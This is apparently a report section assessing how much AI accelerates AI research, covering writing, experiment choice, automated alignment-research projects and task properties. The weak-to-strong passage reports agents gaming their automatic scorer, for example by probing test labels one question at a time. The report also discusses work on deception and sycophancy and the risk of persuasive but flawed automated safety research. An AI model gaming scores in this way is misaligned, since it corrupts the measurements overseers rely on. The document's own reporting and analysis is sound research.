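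These figures don't measure how many hours AI saves per paper. If authors worked the same hours and produced 36% more papers, each paper would take 27% less time (1 − 1/1.36). Faster writing alone could explain this only if writing had taken up at least 27% of their working time, and at exactly 27%, AI would have had to eliminate all of it. The 60% gain on SSRN would require at least 37%. Something else probably changed too. Authors may have used AI for coding and analysis, worked longer, joined more teams or put less research into each paper.

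The comparison may also exaggerate AI's effect. An author has to post a paper to count as an adopter, so adoption tends to coincide with a productive period, and ambitious authors may adopt new tools sooner. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause. They also left out the core AI fields to keep rapid growth in AI research from distorting the result, so the 36% isn't an estimate for machine learning researchers.

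### Writing in a second language

More recent data also suggest that people use AI more when English is not their first language. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated AI use from words that became more common after ChatGPT appeared. If a share $q$ of papers contains such a word and earlier trends predict a share $p$, then the share of papers with AI help is at least

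$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%. Even if every abstract written with AI help contained the word, at least 25% of abstracts (0.17/0.67) must have had such help. Combining many words gives a higher and probably more accurate estimate.

By this method, 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help by the end of 2025. For 2025 as a whole, the figure was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest. In passages of equal length, AI use was about twice as common in discussion sections (68%) as in methods sections (32%). The estimates assume that people's own vocabulary would have kept following its earlier trend, which becomes less certain as people pick up words from AI. They also don't show whether AI corrected a sentence or generated it.

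### Fluent writing and careful work

Critics of AI writing worry that reviewers can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of careful research. Clear, sophisticated writing used to take effort, and people who wrote carefully often ran careful experiments too. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by scoring writing complexity based on sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without detected AI help, but a lower chance among papers with it.

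They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. This result is more relevant here than the figures for output because it covers machine learning papers, and it doesn't depend on which preprints had time to reach publication.

The result is good evidence that complex prose has become a poor guide to quality, but weaker evidence that using AI makes the research worse. Reviewers may simply have disliked the style. The detector also misses many authors who edit AI text heavily, so the flagged group probably overrepresents authors who took less care.

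The reply to the critics is that fluency was always an unfair way to judge papers. In Science|Business' *A study suggests AI is helping non-native English speakers write better papers*, the economist Rutzer argues that some researchers used to compete successfully because of better English rather than better content. If everyone's English is good enough, reviewers can judge the content.

This helps authors whose papers might once have been rejected for awkward English despite good experiments, but only if reviewers have time to examine the content. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may instead rely on an author's reputation or institution, which would bring back some of the old unfairness. Leading machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which helps, but checking experiments still takes longer than noticing bad prose. Some of the time authors save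 may therefore become extra work for reviewers.

### Why the whole project hardly gets shorter

Writing takes up only part of a project. In a hypothetical 400-hour project with 60 hours of writing, halving the writing time would speed up the whole project by only 1.08x, and eliminating it would speed it up by 1.18x.

The slowest part of writing a paper, working out what to say, may also be the hardest for AI to take over. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), researchers chose up to two stages of paper writing that took them the most time. Conceptualisation received 35% of the choices, compared with 21% for writing the introduction and 3% for formatting references.

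Authors also find gaps in their argument by writing it down. The researcher might write that removing near-duplicates helps because the model sees more varied problems. While looking for a result to cite, she realises that the filter also made the average document shorter, and that she never tested whether this explains the gain. She now needs another set of runs, which will make the project longer but the paper better.

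An AI that drafts a paragraph from a researcher's results could give a smoothly worded explanation that she accepts because it matches what she already believes. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that authors who only proofread AI text may reflect less and miss weak arguments. She can reduce this risk by writing down each claim and its evidence before she asks AI for a draft. This uses some of the time AI saves, but it can reveal a missing experiment, which is much easier to add before submission than after a reviewer has rejected the paper for lacking it.

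## Choosing experiments and judging results

The researcher noticed that her filter had also shortened the average document, which none of her experiments covered. An agent could probably launch the missing experiments within the hour, but someone first has to decide which ones to run.

Research judgement covers at least four decisions. A researcher first chooses a question, such as why removing near-duplicates from the training text helps. She then designs a test, perhaps by training a model on text of the same average length with the duplicates left in. If the first run shows a difference of half a point, she picks the next step, which could be repeating the run, trying a larger model or rereading the code that filters the text. Finally, she decides what the results mean and whether to believe them.

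People still make most decisions about which experiments to run and how to judge the results. Planning is a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents write, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people at the company still decide whether to scale up or pause a system. A bad decision can waste weeks of work, so studies of judgement mostly compare the quality of choices rather than how long they take to make.

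### Picking the next step

Anthropic has tested whether its models would choose better next steps than its researchers did. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In 129 of them, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

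Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so a merely sensible suggestion from Claude had a good chance of beating the researcher's choice. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude now has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic itself warns that the comparison isn't like-for-like.

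A footnote gives the other half of the picture. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This second set has the opposite bias. A fair figure depends on how often researchers go astray. If a share $f$ of their decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves, the model picks the better step in a share

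$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f)$$

of all decisions. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to about 24%. The model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if she went astray in over 68% of her decisions. (This treats every decision as one of the two kinds and assumes that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview.)

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both figures come from the same 129 moments. The difference is about 17 moments, which is decent evidence of improvement but not a precise measurement. The judge also had the results of the researcher's choice but could only estimate what the model's choice would have led to.

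A model could still be useful as a second opinion, but whether its advice saves time depends on the researcher's own judgement. In a hypothetical case, a researcher makes ten decisions, one of which starts a five-hour detour, and spends five minutes reading a model's suggestion for each one. If she takes the suggestion only when it is better than her plan, she spends 50 minutes reading and avoids an average of 3.2 hours of detour. But if she abandons even one good plan for a suggestion that wastes five hours, she loses more time than she saves.

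### Research ideas before and after testing

AI can produce research ideas in seconds, and they look good on paper. In one study, experts rated AI ideas as more novel than those of other experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out some of the same ideas to see how well they worked in practice.

Each researcher chose topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Other experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and code.

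| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores. They also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects this difference could be chance. The safest conclusion is that the AI ideas' early lead disappeared once people tested them.

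This is partly because reviewers of an untested idea tend to assume it will work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the idea had worked, and they also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs. The AI ideas were also less realistic. Six of them proposed evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

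All the ideas concerned prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. An idea's score on paper was usually a poor guide to how it did in practice. That finding will probably last longer, because it also depends on the reviewers' judgment.

Because each test takes about 100 hours, most research groups gain much more from knowing which ideas to skip than from having more ideas. Anthropic reports that work with its models has produced far more new ideas and projects than its staff can pursue.

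### Predicting which idea will win

This kind of judgement is at least partly trainable. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety rules. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They also gave the model a tool for finding related papers and tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

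| Test | Who predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,585 pairs | GPT-4.1 without training on past results | about 52% |
| All 1,585 pairs | Trained system | 77% |
| 45 pairs on language processing | Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| 45 pairs on language processing | Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| 45 pairs on language processing | Trained system | 64.4% |
| Unpublished ideas | Trained system | 63.6% |

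The experts did no better than chance in their own fields, although they spent only about nine minutes on each prediction. The system predicted seven more of the 45 pairs correctly than they did, and only two more than the best expert on each topic. The full test set is large enough for its results to be convincing.

A paper's new method usually beats the older ones it is compared against, so a model might do well just by spotting the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. The last row of the table is the best guide for a researcher with untested ideas, because it uses projects from the study by Si and colleagues that were unpublished at the time.

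Even a good predictor saves less time than these figures might suggest. Say a researcher has two ideas, only one of which works, and each takes 100 hours to test. If she picks one at random and tries the other when it fails, she needs 150 hours on average to find the one that works. A predictor that is right 64% of the time cuts this to 136 hours (a 1.1x speedup), and one that is right 77% of the time cuts it to 123 hours (1.2x). The saving can be larger when she has dozens of ideas and can test only a few.

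*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards. Leaderboards provide many training examples because they record which method scored higher, but they don't record whether the research question was worth studying.

### The weak-to-strong project

Agents can also make a series of decisions on their own. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

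Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

In an invented example, the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong student would get 80% if trained on correct answers. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 23% of the 20-point gap, and one that brings it to 79.4% recovers 97%.

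Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Together they worked 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They used only methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The result is still impressive, but it doesn't show that an agent is four times as good a researcher.

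The methods also had trouble in new settings. The best one also worked on maths and coding problems, but a second worked on maths and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they set up this test badly, and they note that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they started with.

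Besides choosing the problem, people helped by giving each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. The group then improved faster and finished higher than when the agents chose their own directions, because undirected agents soon settled on a few familiar approaches. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance worked much worse. Many of these ideas sounded principled but failed, much like the AI ideas that Si and colleagues tested.

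The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. On the maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, so it didn't need the teacher. The team had worked hard to prevent cheating but predicted none of these tricks. Although the agents designed every experiment, people had to work repeatedly on the test to make it measure what they intended.

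### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up study in August 2026 used Claude Opus 4.8 and covered more problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), in small language models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method was trained for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

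The score combined three to five benchmarks per behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result a method had closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 27% but have a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. The evaluation also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

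For all ten behaviours, the best methods beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't improve them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers offered about four ideas per behaviour.

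Choosing the best of many attempts inflates the result, as it did with the 1,000 random features. If chance typically moved each score by two points, the best of 150 identical methods would score about five points too high, and the best of four about two points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison with people.

They also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, and giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either, but in the weak-to-strong project, human directions made a clear difference. The newer model may need less guidance, but all the agents in the August study first read a survey of published methods, so even those without a human idea had plenty of human research to start from. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods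 built on the same published approach.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked agents to answer them and write a conference paper. One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the results.

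The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in the August study, and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for GPUs. They did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. Nearly all the colleagues Kirgis surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept. The reviewers thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The problems began when the experiments gave poor results. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but it argued that no such detector could exist instead of trying something new. The reviewer pointed out that a handful of failures can't support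 that conclusion. The other agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

Both agents had an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but less interesting. The AI reviews also listed the most serious flaws among minor ones, where they were easy to miss. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a related weakness, that AI reviews focus on technical validity and give too little weight to novelty.

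Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol spent all the money in just over two days but ended with similar flaws.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and might have preferred similar ones. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had nothing to report. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose as a possible bias. Stronger models have since come out, so the low scores may be out of date. The contrast between the engineering and the research is harder to attribute to these limitations, because the same agents did both.

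### Problems with a fixed score

People chose the problem in all three projects. In the two successful ones, they also chose a fixed scoring method, which the agents used to measure their progress after each attempt.

| Project | Model | How the agents could tell they were improving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | Claude Opus 4.6 | Share of the gap recovered, from an automatic scorer | 97%, against 23% for two people |
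| Ten alignment failures | Claude Opus 4.8 | Progress on several benchmarks, from an automatic scorer | Beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours compared |
| Two unpublished papers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Their own judgement and AI reviews | Both papers rejected |

Opus 4.8 did well with a score and badly without one, so a weak model can't be the whole explanation. The projects differ in other ways too. Meeting a conference's standard is harder than improving on a benchmark, and the searches for training methods had more agents. But the score also left the agents with much less to judge. It determined which changes to keep, as in the loop in Karpathy's autoresearch, and what counted as an answer, which the agents in the third project had to work out for themselves.

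None of the three projects tested whether an agent can choose a good problem. The evidence on that is weaker than the evidence on ideas or next steps.

Interpreting a result is also difficult without a score, because a wrong interpretation may look convincing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on AI safety includes many tasks that people struggle to supervise, so agents could produce persuasive work with errors that neither the agents nor people notice. A team would then wrongly believe that it had made a model safe. Agents can be careful about individual numbers. When a follow-up experiment seemed to overturn the detector paper's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. But it drew a wrong general conclusion from correct numbers.

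### How much judgement matters

One view is that judgement is now the main limit on what AI can do for research. Agents already write the code and run the experiments, but Anthropic says people still have an advantage in judgement. The rejected papers support this view, since more engineering would not have got them accepted.

Poor judgement can also cancel the gains from faster work. For example, a group might run 30 experiments a month and learn something from ten of them. If agents let it run 90, but only one in nine is informative because people think less about each one, the group still learns from ten experiments a month and pays for three times as much computing.

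The opposing view is that most research needs little of this skill. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which agents do well. Even if Claude never develops good taste, each researcher can direct many more experiments than before. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* reaches a similar conclusion. It lists time-consuming jobs that AI could take over while people keep making the decisions, such as writing code to a researcher's instructions, looking for bugs and watching runs.

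This argument is convincing that agents can save people a lot of time without having any research taste, if people spend most of their week on jobs that agents can do. It is less convincing that research will progress faster, because it assumes that people can direct many more experiments without choosing worse ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need taste or just enough variety. If taste means picking directions that turn out well, a group could instead try many different ones and keep what works, provided it can afford the attempts. In the August study, 150 attempts of 30 minutes each come to 75 GPU-hours, or $225 at $3 an hour. Full-size runs of a large model cost too much for this approach, so the choice of experiment matters much more there.

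Researchers disagree about how much those choices could improve. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five current or former employees of leading AI companies expected if every worker had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One thought people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits any improvement. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better selection could help a great deal. Because only five people were asked, and about a hypothetical company, their answers mainly show that insiders hadn't settled the question in March 2024.

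A third view is that judgement matters but AI will learn it. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% on next steps is only an early sign of this. The rise from about 52% to 77% in predicting winning ideas is stronger evidence, because it came from training on past results.

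But that training needed thousands of pairs with a known winner. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that the outcomes that show an idea was good are rare and come long after the idea. Training models to choose questions is harder still, because nobody can look up what would have happened if a group had spent the year on something else. So training will probably make models better at choosing between two methods before it makes them better at choosing what to study. Anthropic, despite its optimism, calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce that kind of judgement.

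## Which properties of a task predict the gain

Claude Opus 4.8 did well on research problems that could be scored automatically and badly on those that couldn't. The model was the same in both cases, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks.

### Six properties

At least six properties of a task could affect how much time AI saves on it:

- Checking cost: the human time needed to find out whether an output is right. Looking at a plot takes a minute, while finding a subtle mistake in a training program can take days.
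- Specification: how completely someone can write down what counts as a good result before the work starts. "The same output as the old program, but faster" is nearly complete, while "an interesting experiment" is not.
- Feedback speed: how soon an agent can find out whether an attempt worked. A compiler error appears in seconds, and a conference's reviews take months.
- Local knowledge: what people in a group know but haven't written down, such as which of two answer fields in a dataset is unreliable.
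- Familiarity: how common similar work is in the model's training data.
- Cost of an unnoticed mistake: the time and computing wasted before someone finds it.

These properties affect different parts of the net time. Instructing and steering the AI takes longer when the task is vaguely specified or requires a lot of local knowledge. Slow feedback and unfamiliar work raise the chance of failure. An unnoticed mistake adds time only after the task seems finished.

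### The ten tasks compared

The ratings in this table are this report's own judgements, based on the evidence for each task. A "Yes" always favours AI. The last column is also a judgement, because people have timed very few of these tasks with and without AI.

| Task | Cheap to check | Well specified | Quick feedback | Little local knowledge | Familiar | Mistakes cost little | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
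| Routine code | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Large |
| Migrating code | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Large |
| Writing kernels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Large |
| Managing training runs | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Moderate |
| Finding silent errors | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Small |
| Building datasets | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Large for labelling, small for choosing |
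| Reproducing results | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Moderate |
| Searching the literature | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Writing papers | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Moderate |
| Choosing experiments | No | No | No | No | No | No | Small |

Of the properties in the table, quick feedback best matches the time saved, shown in the last column. Only routine code, migration and kernels have a "Yes" for quick feedback, and AI saves a lot of time on all three. Familiarity matches poorly, because AI saves a lot of time on kernels, which are unfamiliar, and less on papers, which are very familiar.

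This evidence is weak because it covers only ten tasks, and the person who rated them already knew how well AI does on each. Several of the properties also tend to occur together, so the table can't separate their effects.

Comparing two versions of the same task is more informative than comparing different tasks. DeepSeek-R1 did much better at writing kernels when it could test and refine them, although it also had more attempts. Pass rates on ARE-bench fell sharply once project conventions counted, which suggests that knowledge of the particular project matters a lot too. How fully the task is specified probably also matters, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about three times as often at copying data into a database as at working out what the requested tables should contain.

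### Tasks with cheap checks

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they use agents. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), when progress is easy to verify, as in rebuilding programs, finding security flaws and optimising code, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at tasks that require strategic judgement, stealth or predicting an adversary's behaviour.

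Easy checking could help explain the gap between writing kernels and choosing experiments, but it may not be the only cause. In MirrorCode, one of the benchmarks METR cites, agents can run the original program on any input. Epoch AI describes the program, its documentation and the example tests as a precise specification. Agents might do well on MirrorCode because of the specification, the easy checks or both.

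*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that the 50% time horizon is roughly 20 times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's usual tasks. One researcher made this estimate, partly from unpublished tests, after earlier expecting a gap of only about four times.

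The proposed explanation is that companies can train models on tasks that are easy to check, and an agent can keep testing and correcting its work during such a task. An agent that makes a bad decision then loses some time but can still finish.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His five conditions are that people agree on what a good solution is, and that checks take seconds, can run in parallel, closely track quality, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Karpathy made a similar claim in November 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison, and added that an agent must be able to start over.

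Writing kernels comes close to meeting all these conditions, while choosing a research question fails most of them. Wei supports his "law" partly by pointing out that AI has solved most benchmarks, but people mainly build benchmarks for tasks they can check easily. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* raises the related concern that models may be improving at hard-to-check tasks, such as proposing research ideas, before anyone can see the improvement in daily use.

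Little current AI research meets Redwood Research's standard for being cheap to check. One task that meets it is writing an optimised version of an experiment from a precise description, because an agent can compare its version with a slow, correct one at small scale. Optimising a full-size training run often falls short because each check requires an expensive experiment.

### What automated tests miss

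Even when a task has a quick automated test, people may still have to spend a lot of time checking the results. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. They would have rejected between half and two thirds of these changes, depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*.

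The maintainers also approved only 68% of the human-written changes in the same review, so some of the rejections reflect strict standards. METR notes that agents had one attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after feedback. Even so, the tests missed things that maintainers cared about. Reviewers in an earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), looked for problems such as inadequate tests, missing documentation and poor formatting, as well as wrong behaviour.

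For a one-off experiment, a researcher may not care about formatting or documentation, so a passing test is stronger evidence that the code is usable. She should still worry about errors that change the result, because tests can miss them. For example, kernels written by several agents passed their own tests but broke the models they were meant to speed up.

### Untidy tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested whether messy tasks are harder for agents than tidy ones of the same length. Each of METR's longer tasks got one point for every "messiness" factor it had, out of 16. These factors included unclear scoring, no way to check an answer, a changing environment and a limited resource. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

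Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. Models would succeed at a task with a messiness score of 8 about 39 percentage points less often than at a task of the same length with average messiness. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that task length did not. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably makes the effect look larger.

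Notes on individual runs suggest that weak feedback was one problem. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to work out a hidden function when each question about it was costly. Agents often couldn't tell whether their answers were right.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's main result should have been performance on the messier half of its tasks, because that half is closer to real work and no model succeeded on more than 30% of it. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier. Success rates rose about equally on both halves. On tasks shorter than an hour, both rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Models may therefore lag on messier tasks without being permanently unable to do them.

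It can be hard to guess which kinds of untidiness will matter. Kwa and colleagues replaced helpful file names with meaningless ones and asked for a fact from one of the files. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original request mentioned an "AR report", but the file was named "ARA report". The model often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly.

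### A direct test of 25 properties

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested a longer list of properties. GPT-5.4 explored each of METR's longer tasks and rated it on about 25 properties, including whether an agent could check its score with little effort and whether the task resembled typical training data. The ratings had almost no relationship with how much better or worse four recent models did than the task's length predicted.

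The only property with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction was whether an agent could solve the task just by combining approaches it already knew. The effect was barely significant, and on just one of three measures.

This is the strongest evidence against a simple account based on task properties. But METR can score almost all of these tasks automatically, and most involve software, so some of the properties that matter most varied little. A study that included choosing a research question or reviewing a literature would be a fairer test. The ratings were also mostly yes or no, and the analyst checked only a few by hand. The analyst still believes AI is much stronger at some tasks than others, but now thinks it's harder to explain the difference with simple, measurable properties.

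The one positive result fits Redwood Research's experience with large projects. Its agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on software projects that were easy to check. On an AI research task that was also easy to check, they made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. They had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. The research task started from something people had already optimised well, so the comparison isn't exact.

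Prime Intellect's agents had a similar problem when searching for a better optimizer. Although every run gave them a score, they could combine known methods but made no progress when they had to use new ideas. The need for new ideas is therefore probably a seventh property that predicts the gain. It overlaps with familiarity, but a task can involve familiar tools and still require a new idea.

### Andrew Ng's order

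In April 2026, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng, in *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*, ranked four kinds of software work by how much agents speed them up:

1. Front-end development, such as building web pages. Agents know the popular languages well, and they can open a page in a browser and fix what looks wrong.
2. Back-end development, such as the code that answers requests for product data. Developers have to steer agents through unusual cases, and a bug can corrupt a database without an obvious symptom.
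3. Infrastructure, such as keeping a busy website reliable. Models know less about the trade-offs, and finding the right setup often requires slow testing.
4. Research. Agents write code and help track experiments, but forming hypotheses and interpreting results take up much of the work.

Ng's reasons cover most of the six properties. Front-end work is familiar and gives quick feedback, while mistakes in a database can be serious and hard to notice. He bases his ranking on his experience of managing teams, gives no timings, and calls it an extreme simplification. "Research" in particular combines very different tasks, such as rewriting a kernel, where an agent may save a researcher weeks, and choosing a question, where it may save nothing.

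### Hard cases

Quick, inexpensive tests are a better explanation than familiarity for how much AI helps with a task. GPU code is much rarer than ordinary Python or JavaScript, yet agents have improved enough at writing GPU kernels to beat some that experts spent months tuning.

Those same tests may also have made kernels less rare in training, because a company can generate thousands of practice problems and use the tests to score the answers automatically. CUDA Agent was trained on kernels this way. METR has similarly suggested precise specifications and training on similar tasks as explanations for strong results on MirrorCode. If training explains most of the gain, a good test for an unusual task would probably bring less improvement than agents have shown on kernels, though DeepSeek-R1's gain from refinement suggests it would still bring some.

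In a literature search, a researcher can ask for every paper on a topic in one sentence, and the papers are familiar material. But she has to search again herself to find out whether an agent missed any. Search tools do much better when she wants one particular paper, which she can recognise from the abstract. Both requests are easy to specify, so ease of specification can't explain the difference in performance.

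Papers are familiar too, but they are slow to check. Monperrus, a software researcher, points out that AI can now generate a whole paper in minutes, while each submission takes reviewers hours to assess.

Checking matters for labelling web pages too, even though nobody could check 460,000 scores by hand. One wrong score hardly affects the dataset, so a sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If a researcher checks 400 random pages and finds 40 wrong scores (invented numbers), the overall error rate is probably between 7% and 13%, which she may be able to accept. The sample is less reassuring if the errors mostly affect one group of texts, as when a quality filter removes nearly everything written in a dialect.

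### Task length as a rival explanation

Task length is easier to measure than the six properties, and it predicts success well on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the time a task takes people explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success.

Some of that may come from properties other than length, since longer tasks also tended to be messier. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that, with only about 230 tasks in the suite, the results depend a lot on which types of task happen to be common at each length.

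Task length is a much weaker predictor across different kinds of work. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Similarly, in OpenAI's records, its agents' success rates differed by 11 percentage points between two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, but by 54 points between monitoring runs and writing inference code. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more the kind of work matters than length, because the two length groups are close together and monitoring tasks may also be shorter.

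Short tasks can also be hard to hand over to AI. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet writing them is still an important part of people's work.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues ran a small test on METR's own code, in which one task was to add simple comments to ten Python files. The code's maintainers took less than five minutes, an outside contractor took 93 minutes, and agents failed in all 30 runs. Across several such tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the contractors' times predicted the agents' success better than the maintainers' times did. Contractors and agents both lacked local knowledge, but contractors had more trouble with unfamiliar tools and agents with the wider context of the project.

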